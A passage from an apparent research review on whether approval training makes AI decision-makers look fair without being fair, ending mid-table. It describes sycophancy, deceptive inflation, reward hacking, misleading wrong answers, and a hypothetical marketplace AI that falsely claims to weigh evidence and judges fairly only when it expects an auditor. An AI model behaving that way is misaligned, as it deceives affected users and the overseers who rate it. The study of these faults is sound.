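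MacCoun finds no sign in the surveys that disadvantaged minorities care more about procedure than others do, and members of minorities who identify weakly with the wider society care about it less. This counts against the critics, since one would expect disadvantaged people to care more if they were especially easy to placate with procedure. Many of the best-established effects also come from civil disputes between two ordinary people, where accepting the result does little to sustain an unjust system. The psychology of hearings is therefore not enough to support Haney's argument about national inequality, though Cohen's narrower argument, about an employer with something to gain, needs much less support.

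### When the listener hides that nothing can change

Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experimenter was open with students that what they said would not change the decision, so they knew what he was offering when he invited them to speak. Respect for the speaker is a good reason to hold that kind of hearing. The marketplace in the refund example could do the same by telling the buyer that it refuses all claims of $100 or more, and inviting her to describe what happened if she would like someone to know.

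In the courteous letter, the marketplace instead assures the buyer that it has weighed both sides. The relational account itself explains why the defence largely fails here. If people value voice because it shows that an authority takes them seriously, the marketplace has given the buyer false evidence that it does. She feels respected because she thinks her video counted. Someone who knows the video cannot count, and encourages her to think otherwise, is treating her as a person to be managed.

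She may also act on the mistake, because believing that the marketplace considered her video gives her less reason to appeal, complain to a regulator or ask her bank to reverse the payment. The argument from healthy adjustment doesn't excuse this. MacCoun illustrates it with the Serenity Prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, but also for the courage to change what one can and the wisdom to know the difference. The letter makes it harder for the buyer to know whether she can change the decision. The optimism that psychologists consider healthy also mostly comes from people themselves, whereas the marketplace would be encouraging a false belief to save itself trouble.

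The case of the judge who put on a robe for the plaintiff is harder to assess. The plaintiff's testimony was not going to change the settlement terms, but she could still have refused to settle, and the judge may have listened with real attention. Whether the hearing wronged her depends on what she thought it was. If she understood that she was telling her story to a judge before deciding whether to sign, she got what she wanted. But if the robe and the witness chair made her believe a court was weighing her evidence, she gave up her right to a trial partly because she thought she had just had one. MacCoun does not report what the judge told her.

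Listening keeps some of its value when the listener hides that the decision is final. The listener may still sympathise, or learn something that leads to a better rule next year. But they could do both while admitting that the decision is final, so these benefits are no reason to hide it.

The effect of concealment on fairness ratings is less certain, because none of these experiments asked for people's views while pretending that the decision was still open. Lind, Kanfer and Earley expected an empty hearing to be more persuasive when the truth was hidden, since theirs had raised fairness ratings even though participants knew the decision had already been made. They also thought that hidden cases were probably more common outside the laboratory. The agents who sent less after a principal ignored them had seen which rule the principal imposed. A buyer with one refused claim cannot tell that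 the marketplace has a $100 rule, so the marketplace can hide it with little risk of the same resentment.

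## Do people respond to fairness cues from an AI?

The listener in the experiments on voice was a person, but the buyer with the jammed shutter gets her letter from a machine. She may not respond to a machine's courtesy, or its restatement of her case, as she would to a judge's. Several recent experiments with language models are relevant, and the most detailed put an AI into group discussions about money.

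### An AI facilitator for a charity budget

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, had groups of three strangers discuss by text chat how to split donations among charities. They ran two experiments with 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, and paid out $7,200 according to the groups' decisions.

Each group completed three rounds with three charities per round. In each round, members privately divided a budget among the charities, talked for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The researchers told them that groups in closer agreement would have more weight in the real payout, so members had a reason to agree but didn't have to.

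In the first experiment, with 204 people, every round had an AI facilitator. Each group worked with three models in turn (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same brief instruction to help the group reach a consensus. In the second, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator and two with differently instructed versions of Gemini, in random order. One version summarised what members had said and pointed out where they agreed. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, looked for signs of trouble, such as a member staying quiet or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a question or an invitation to speak. Both had instructions to stay neutral and not to introduce their own ideas, so much of what they contributed consisted of fairness cues.

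To measure consensus, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed within a group (D_o) with the disagreement that chance would produce (D_e):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

They rescaled this as (300α + 100) / 4, with limits at 0 and 100. Identical allocations score 100, and agreement no better than chance scores 25. Their main outcome was the increase in score from the first private allocation to the second. The table gives averages from the second experiment.

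| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Variance in members' number of turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

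Neither facilitator had a significant effect on consensus. They had little room to improve it, since the median group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score. Participation didn't become more equal either, as the spread of turns within groups stayed about the same. The principles-based facilitator decided 251 times to invite quieter members to speak, though it did not always post a message after deciding to. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three members combined.

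Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated rounds when asked to compare all three. Those who liked the summarising facilitator best most often praised the structure it gave the discussion (141 mentions), followed by its inclusivity (90). One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". Those who liked the principles-based facilitator best most often praised its questions (134), followed by its inclusivity (106). Across the two facilitators, inclusivity was the most common reason, although it came second for each. People who preferred to talk without an AI did not mention inclusivity. Their main reason, given in 239 answers, was that the group already agreed.

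Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The ratings in the last row of the table complicate that description, because people did not report feeling more heard in the facilitated rounds. They cited inclusion only later, when explaining a preference. The ratings were already close to the maximum, so a small improvement may not have shown up. Participants may also have seen the facilitator trying to include everyone and given that as a sensible reason for their preference, whether or not they had felt left out before. Counting turns is also a crude measure of inclusion. A member who speaks twice and has both points taken up is better included than one who speaks five times to no effect, and the facilitators may have helped in ways that the count doesn't capture.

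The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Participants allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women with the principles-based facilitator than in the rounds without an AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the facilitators repeated splits that individual members had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more prominence and perhaps more authority. If so, the restatement that people take as a sign of listening also changed the result. This explanation fits the summarising facilitator better than the principles-based one, which had the larger effect although summarising was not its main task.

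The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the researchers had not chosen their sample size for it. The shift shows that a facilitator can influence a decision while people describe the facilitator as helping everyone to be heard. It doesn't show that the groups decided wrongly, because nobody can say what share the Global Fund for Women should have received. Parisi and colleagues also say that participants trusted the process more in the facilitated rounds, but in the questionnaires they asked how comfortable and productive the AI made the discussion, not how much people trusted the process.

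The study is therefore good evidence that people's view of a procedure can differ from what the procedure does. It is not evidence that approval training caused the gap, because the researchers varied the models and their instructions but not the training. A model without approval training might have written similar summaries if told to. The researchers also had no human facilitator for comparison, so they couldn't test whether people give an AI more or less credit than a human for the same cues.

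### What people ask of a machine that decides

The facilitators left the decision to the group, but when a machine makes the decision, people may care more about protections against its mistakes, such as an appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested whether job seekers value those protections because they correct mistakes (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026).

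The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options whose features vary randomly and independently, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Each of 1,919 job seekers in the United States made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). Each system also had or lacked each of four procedural features: an explanation, an option to ask for a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

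Offering an appeal to a human raised the chance that someone chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. An opt-out raised it by 12.9 points, an explanation by 12.8 and an audit by 6.8. Giving a human the final decision raised it by 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent (28.5 points).

Applicants valued an appeal about as much at the highest error rate as at the lowest, even though three times as many qualified applicants needed one. If they valued appeals because appeals can reverse mistakes, they should have valued them more when there were more mistakes. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 5 percentage points as negligible. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all fell within that limit, and those for the appeal and the opt-out fell within 3 points. These intervals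 rule out a large effect, which merely failing to find an effect would not do.

In some systems, the AI made a suggestion and a human decided. In others, the AI screened out some applicants and a human chose among the rest. Only the first arrangement lets a human see the people the AI would reject. In this exploratory comparison, applicants preferred it by just 3 points, and there was no sign that the preference grew as wrongful rejections became more common. They seem to have wanted a human in charge without giving much weight to which mistakes the human could catch.

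These results fit the relational account of voice, in which people value a procedure partly for the respect it conveys. Wang and colleagues point out other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that an employer with an error-prone system would run a good appeal, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the true error rate was lower than stated. They may also have counted attractive features without working out how they would interact. Respondents gave substantial credit for the offer of an appeal even though the screen showed only that a review was "Available", not whether appeals ever succeeded.

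Other experiments suggest that people don't expect much scrutiny from a human overseeing an AI either. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 participants about rulings on sentences, bail and arbitration. A human made some of these rulings alone and an algorithm made others, while in the rest a human had the final say after seeing what the algorithm recommended. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge, but adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference overall, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. The reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

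Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The marketplace could do this by paying an employee to click "confirm" on every refusal its $100 rule produces. Wang and colleagues mention a lending experiment in which adding a human supervisor did not make an automated decision seem fairer. They suggest that their own result differed because they specified who decides rather than who supervises. The reviewers in the judicial experiments also kept the final say. Formal authority may reassure people more than the amount of checking a person does. But human reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check.

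### When agreement passes for impartiality

An AI that advises one side of a conflict can also seem fair simply by agreeing with the person it is talking to. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, against the evidence or other people's interests. The extent to which training causes sycophancy is a separate question from how people perceive it.

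In the 2026 *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

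People who received affirming replies rated their own behaviour as more right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.49 points in the live chats. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective, so in Leventhal's terms they did worse on representativeness. Users still rated these replies as better and trusted the AI more, and in the live chats they were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

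Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people who had talked to the critical AI mentioned objectivity about as often. The comments therefore show that taking the user's side didn't make the AI seem less neutral, but they don't show that it made the AI seem more neutral. In the live chats, the critical AI was instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable, and the experiments had no neutral version. The live chats therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from flattery and how much from criticism, or which users were in the right.

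More direct evidence comes from three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025), in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. Some chatbots validated people's views and others challenged them. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. They also preferred the validating ones and came away with more extreme and more certain opinions. Rathje and colleagues traced the change in opinion to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to validation. A chatbot could therefore be pleasant without presenting only one side.

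People can understandably mistake an AI's agreement for accuracy. Someone who is confident in her view expects an accurate adviser to share it, so disagreement looks like bias to her. She can also notice bias against her much more easily than bias in her favour. Favourable decisions make human authorities seem fairer too, and a chatbot gives a user a favourable decision when it tells her she did nothing wrong in a quarrel.

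People can recognise sycophancy, however. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users who were asked directly about signs of sycophancy, such as uncritical agreement, rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on these signs than less sycophantic ones. A user might still not consider a chatbot biased when she notices that it agrees with everything she says, because she thinks she is right. Agreement also does not always earn the most trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave a balanced view, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Only the differences from the opposing chatbot were reported as significant. Many of the experiments that show a preference for sycophancy compare it with opposition, so they may overstate how much people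 want agreement when they could also have a balanced view.

People seem to find an AI less respectful and trust it less when it disagrees with them, even politely. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. People rated its respectfulness at 3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions, at 3.73 against 4.26.

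The ordinary version did not judge disputes neutrally. When Naveed and Fain gave it each side of 1,591 conflicts in turn, it told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6 per cent of them, compared with 19.4 per cent for the objective version and 62.7 per cent for the most sycophantic. The participants could not have known this, since each saw only one side of a conversation about something else. A person's rating of one conversation is evidently a poor guide to whether the model would treat the other party the same way.

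Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone. The objective version may have sounded colder despite its instructions, in which case people were partly responding to its tone. If disagreement alone made it seem less respectful, the problem is harder to solve, because a fair decision-maker has to disagree with somebody. Unlike an adviser, an AI deciding a dispute between a buyer and a seller can't tell both that they have won. It can agree with one of them, but with the other it can rely only on cues such as courtesy and restating their argument.

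### Does distrust of machines protect people?

People often say they don't want machines to judge them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. They also cite experiments in which applicants considered fully automated hiring less fair than hiring that involved a human, even when both performed equally well. If people start from distrust, an AI's assurance that it has weighed both sides may win less trust than the same assurance from a human judge.

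The relational account gives a reason to expect people to respond less to fairness cues from a machine, since a machine is not obviously a member of any group in which people want standing. A buyer might still read a polite letter as a sign of the marketplace's attitude to her, or she might dismiss it as something a program sends to everyone. A 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, is titled "AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact". A cue from a machine can still have some effect, even if it is a weaker one.

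Distrust also depends on what people expect from the human alternative. In an experiment with 318 people, *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* found that 41.4 per cent preferred an AI interviewer when they thought human interviewers might be biased against them, compared with 19.3 per cent when they expected the bias to favour them. Most people chose the human even when they expected bias against them, but the difference suggests that people see AI as impartial and want that impartiality most when they fear a human would treat them unfairly. A customer who suspects that the marketplace's staff side with sellers may therefore welcome an AI.

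Trusting an AI adviser less may not make people much harder to influence. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people identical AI-written replies. They told some of them that a person had written the reply, while the others thought it came from a machine. The human label raised moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity, by 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 7. People also thought the replies were better. But the label had no significant effect on how right they believed they were or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either.

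Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether explicit warnings would help by having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, with either no banner or one of three. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising if people already knew. The other two added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Both lowered moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made it seem slightly less objective. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were, how willing they were to make amends, or how understood and cared for they felt.

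This gap between trust and influence is less certain than it looks, because the experiment may have missed a slight reduction in the chatbot's influence. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals include reductions of about 0.2, as large as the fall in moral trust. The result for feeling understood is more relevant to fairness cues. Telling people that a chatbot might validate them regardless did not noticeably reduce how understood they felt.

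None of these experiments compared reactions to the same courteous refusal under a human's name and an AI's. The closest is another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, in which 804 people read a warm or neutral reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Warmth did not affect how right people thought they were. According to the 2025 version of the paper, it raised moral trust by 0.41 points when the reply told people they were wrong, though that estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.78. The estimates imply no such benefit when the reply took their side. Research on human authorities also found that considerate treatment matters most when the news is bad. However, the warm replies in this experiment sounded like a close friend rather than a complaints department, and the AI was only giving an opinion, whereas the marketplace's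 letter costs the buyer $180.

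## Why would training on human approval reward the appearance of fairness?

If people give credit for courtesy and restated arguments, the data that developers use to train models will reflect some of that credit. This can happen even if raters care more about a correct decision than about courtesy, because they can always see the courtesy but can only sometimes tell whether the decision is correct.

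### From choices to a reward

Developers usually assume that a rater's choices reflect a score for each answer, and that the rater tends to choose the answer with the higher score. In the standard model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent.

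The reward model gives each answer to a request a numerical score. Developers adjust the model until the differences between its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. With enough data, it will reproduce the raters' systematic preferences, including their biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a tilt in the learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

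The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to request x with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r is the reward, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^β. Real training only approximates this. Developers can also apply the same kind of pressure without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is known as best-of-N selection.

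### An invented example with refund letters

Suppose raters compare letters that decide refund disputes. In this invented example, fairness cues add 1 to a letter's score. A correct decision adds 2, but only when the rater checks the evidence, which happens in 20 per cent of cases.

| Comparison | Rater does not check | Rater checks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter with cues beats correct letter without | 73% | 27% | 64% |
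| Correct letter with cues beats wrong letter with cues | 50% | 88% | 58% |
| Correct letter with cues beats correct letter without | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Correct letter with cues beats wrong letter without | 73% | 95% | 78% |

The courteous but wrong letter beats the curt but correct one in 64 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 73 + 0.2 × 27). Raters would have to check half the cases for the two letters to break even, because the wrong letter leads by one point when they don't check and trails by one point when they do. When both letters are courteous, the correct one wins only 58 per cent of the time, so the signal for correctness is weak even though raters care twice as much about correctness as about cues.

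The reward model inherits this imbalance. If raters saw every pairing of the four kinds of letter equally often, the best-fitting reward model would give about 0.95 points for cues and 0.32 for a correct decision. It would give cues about three times as much weight as correctness, even though raters who check the decision give correctness twice as much weight as cues.

Suppose the developer trains an assistant against this reward with β set to 5. At the start, half its letters contain cues and half its decisions are correct, with no connection between the two. Training raises the share of letters with cues to 99 per cent and the share of correct decisions to 83 per cent. Accuracy improves because a letter that is both courteous and correct earns the highest reward.

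The result is worse in hard disputes. Suppose the obvious reading of the evidence is misleading, and the assistant starts out correct in only 5 per cent of such cases. The same training raises that to 21 per cent, so the assistant still decides about four in five of these disputes wrongly, while 99 per cent of its letters again contain cues that suggest a careful hearing. The pressure towards empty cues is greatest in disputes where substance is hard to produce, which are also the ones where the parties most need a real hearing.

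These figures hold only if the reward model can recognise a correct decision as reliably as a rater who checks it. If the model is less reliable, correctness will earn even less reward.

### What the argument depends on

The argument depends on four conditions: raters respond to cues of fairness, they cannot see the model's decision rule, the cues are easier to produce than actual fairness, and optimisation is strong.

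There is good evidence that raters respond to some surface features. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, who scored several models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for the same increase in relevance to the prompt. Raters also thought that longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints. This suggests that a letter restating both sides at length might seem more even-handed, although the study shows only associations.

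The evidence that courtesy wins approval is mixed. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), politeness markers had almost no correlation with which answer people chose (−0.007). But warmth seems to affect the reactions that users volunteer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of Meta's assistant would give a message a "love" reaction. The model often gave its highest scores to emotionally rich, empathetic messages, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. None of these datasets consists of decisions about disputes, where the experiments on human authorities suggest that respectful treatment matters more.

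If raters gave no credit for cues, a correct letter in the invented example would beat a wrong one 58 per cent of the time whatever its tone, and training would push only towards correctness. However, a reward model can respond to features that raters ignore or dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, vagueness or agreement with the user. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (0.36). Vagueness produced some of the largest disagreements between people and the reward model. An assurance that the marketplace has "weighed both sides carefully" is vague because it doesn't mention any particular evidence.

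If training stops rewarding one cue, the model may also learn to rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length during training in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). The model's answers became shorter but more confident, and they became less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when raters see only part of what a model did, approval training favours whatever looks best given their beliefs about the rest. In one example, an AI installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The AI can suppress error messages, so a log without errors may mean that an installation failed and the AI hid the failure. If raters tend to take a log without errors as a sign of success, hiding errors earns more approval than showing them.

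Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a model gains approval by making raters overestimate its work. The AI does this in the courteous refund letter when it claims to have weighed evidence that had no effect on its decision. They also describe overjustification, in which a model performs worse in order to reassure the rater. A marketplace AI might fill most of its letter with a summary of every message in the dispute and leave no room to explain how to appeal. Under their assumptions, if the behaviour that earns the most approval isn't the best behaviour, it must involve at least one of these faults.

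Raters can remove the AI's incentive to hide error messages by assuming that a clean log probably conceals a failure. But if they are so sceptical that they assume a short log means the AI did nothing, the AI learns to produce long logs. Raters of refund letters would therefore need to know how often an assurance of careful consideration is true, which they can hardly learn from the letters themselves.

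If raters in the invented example always checked the evidence, they would choose the correct letter without cues over the wrong letter with cues 73 per cent of the time. No study has measured how often raters check, but an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that they pay close attention. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page asking for the explanation secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people failed to notice 91 per cent of the time. This is only indirect evidence about checking, because people can forget an answer they read carefully.

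Cues of fairness can be easier to produce than a correct decision. A model can restate the buyer's argument by rephrasing text it already has, but deciding her case correctly may require comparing a serial number in a video with one in the listing. In the invented example, suppose each letter could have either the cues or a correct decision, but not both, and the assistant started by writing equal numbers of each kind. The same training would then make the decisions worse, raising the share of courteous but wrong letters from 50 to 96 per cent.

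Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result by adapting an economic model of employees with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In their version, an AI divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. The unmeasured dimensions get no more effort than they should, and usually less. They conclude that this distortion is structural and that developers can't eliminate it by fixing individual faults.

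The proof assumes that each kind of effort affects only one dimension of quality, which isn't always true of a hearing. To restate the seller's point about the serial number accurately, a model must at least identify it, which is part of considering it. If the same work makes a hearing both look fair and be fair, or if the model can easily do the work for both, the distortion may be small. Better models should therefore do well in simple disputes, although developers will probably also give them harder ones.

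If β, the strength of optimisation, were near zero, the assistant would keep writing roughly as it did before approval training. Its letters might still be courteous without being honest, since a model can pick up the manner of a complaints department from its pretraining text, but approval training wouldn't be the cause of that courtesy.

Shapira and colleagues prove that how much training changes any behaviour depends on the behaviour's covariance with e^(β r), where r is the reward, across the starting model's answers. Training increases a behaviour if it is more common among the answers with the highest rewards. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, because training then has little variation to select from. They tested the prediction on factual questions from users who had stated a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For 30 to 40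 per cent of the prompts, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. Stronger best-of-N selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

More optimisation therefore doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting harder for high scores does no damage. Optimisation becomes harmful when the errors favour a particular kind of answer, as they favour courteous letters in the invented example. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built an extreme case by rewarding a legal model only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent, mainly because its answers ran out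 of space before reaching a verdict. They designed that reward by hand, so the result shows what strong optimisation can do with a bad reward, not what raters prefer.

### Why more careful raters would not be enough

Even a rater who checks every letter's evidence can miss an unfair procedure. Checking shows whether the decision is correct, but the price rule sometimes reaches the correct decision by luck, and the rater would then give the letter full credit.

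A rater could detect the price rule only by comparing many cases. Approval training usually makes this impossible, because the reward r(x, y) applies to one request and one answer. Consistency is a relationship between decisions, so a rater can't judge it from a single letter. The people in Tyler's survey were similarly limited, since they had only one encounter to judge from. A rater could penalise the price rule whenever it gave a wrong result, but not for treating two buyers with equally good evidence differently.

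Raters also often hear only one side. When a user asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel, the rater reads only the user's account, and the rater may be the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief that a good answer would correct. In the marketplace, such a rater would be a buyer or seller judging the decision in their own case, and would probably rate it higher if they won.

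Collecting ratings from both parties might not solve this. Every decision in a refund dispute has a winner and a loser, so the winner's approval and the loser's disapproval could largely cancel out. Courtesy, which both parties can appreciate, would then be a reliable way to raise the average rating, while a correct decision would raise it little unless the loser admitted that it was correct.

Another limitation is that the reward model can evaluate only the reasons a letter gives, not what produced the decision. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show this with math problems in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave a language model a set of problems, included the solution to the one it had to solve, and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model took points off correct answers that admitted using the solution, because this broke the instruction, but gave high scores to correct answers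 that didn't mention it. The reward model couldn't check whether an answer without an admission was honest.

When Ferreira and colleagues used this reward to choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 93.3 per cent, while the share of answers that admitted using the solution fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent. Replacing the solution with an unrelated one lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so the model was evidently still using the solution it was given.

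A refund letter that says "we refuse all claims of $100 or more" is like the answer that admits using the solution. A rater would probably prefer a letter that refuses the same claim by citing insufficient evidence. If the price rule determines both decisions, the reward favours the false explanation over the true one. A human rater reading the letters couldn't do better than the reward model, because the false explanation may be plausible. The rater would need other evidence about how the model decides, such as whether the decision changes when someone changes only the video.

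### A habit of style or a strategy for approval?

Training can make courteous letters more common simply because they earned more reward, whether or not the model wants approval or knows that anyone is rating it. Training can also spread a habit that the reward doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) demonstrated this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but some answers also had an irrelevant trait. Training increased the trait when it was more common among good answers and reduced it when it was more common among bad ones. If no answer had the trait, training could not create it.

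Fairness cues could become more common even if raters were indifferent to them. Careful writers often restate both sides' arguments, so the better letters in the training data may contain more restatements. A model rewarded for good letters would then restate arguments more often, and might keep doing so even when it hadn't considered them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. During training, a reward-seeking model can be indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend, because both earn high rewards whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

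To separate them, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The training run focused on capabilities, so this shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that training on human approval does. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because thinking about reward can help in all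 of them.

The two explanations predict different behaviour from the marketplace's AI. If courtesy is only a habit, the AI should write the same kind of letter whether or not it has information about who will judge it. If it is seeking approval, its decisions may also depend on that information. It might examine the video when it expects a grader to check the evidence, and otherwise apply the $100 rule and write a courteous refusal. If it recognised an auditor, the auditor would then see a fair hearing that ordinary buyers don't get.

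## Has approval training been shown to have this effect?

Direct evidence would come from an experiment that trained a model on people's ratings of how fair its decisions were. Researchers would then give the model new cases and measure how fair new raters found its procedure and how much the evidence in each case affected its decisions. If the ratings rose but the decisions became no more responsive to evidence, training would have made the model look fairer without making it fairer. Training a second copy to make correct decisions would show whether training on ratings caused this result or any further training would have.

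No published experiment appears to have tested whether approval training has this effect. A related paper, *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), trains a small reward model on labels that mark steps of reasoning as fair or unfair. It uses the scores only to weight several chains of reasoning in the final answer, not to train the model that makes the decision. The labels also describe the reasoning, not how the people affected felt about it. The existing evidence is indirect and concerns related faults such as persuasive wrong answers, flattery and racial bias.

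### Wrong answers that people accept

Much of the support for the claim that training can raise approval without raising correctness comes from one experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known right answers. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

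For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward had a 0.59 correlation with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

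People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, with the story on the screen. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for accurate verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
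|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
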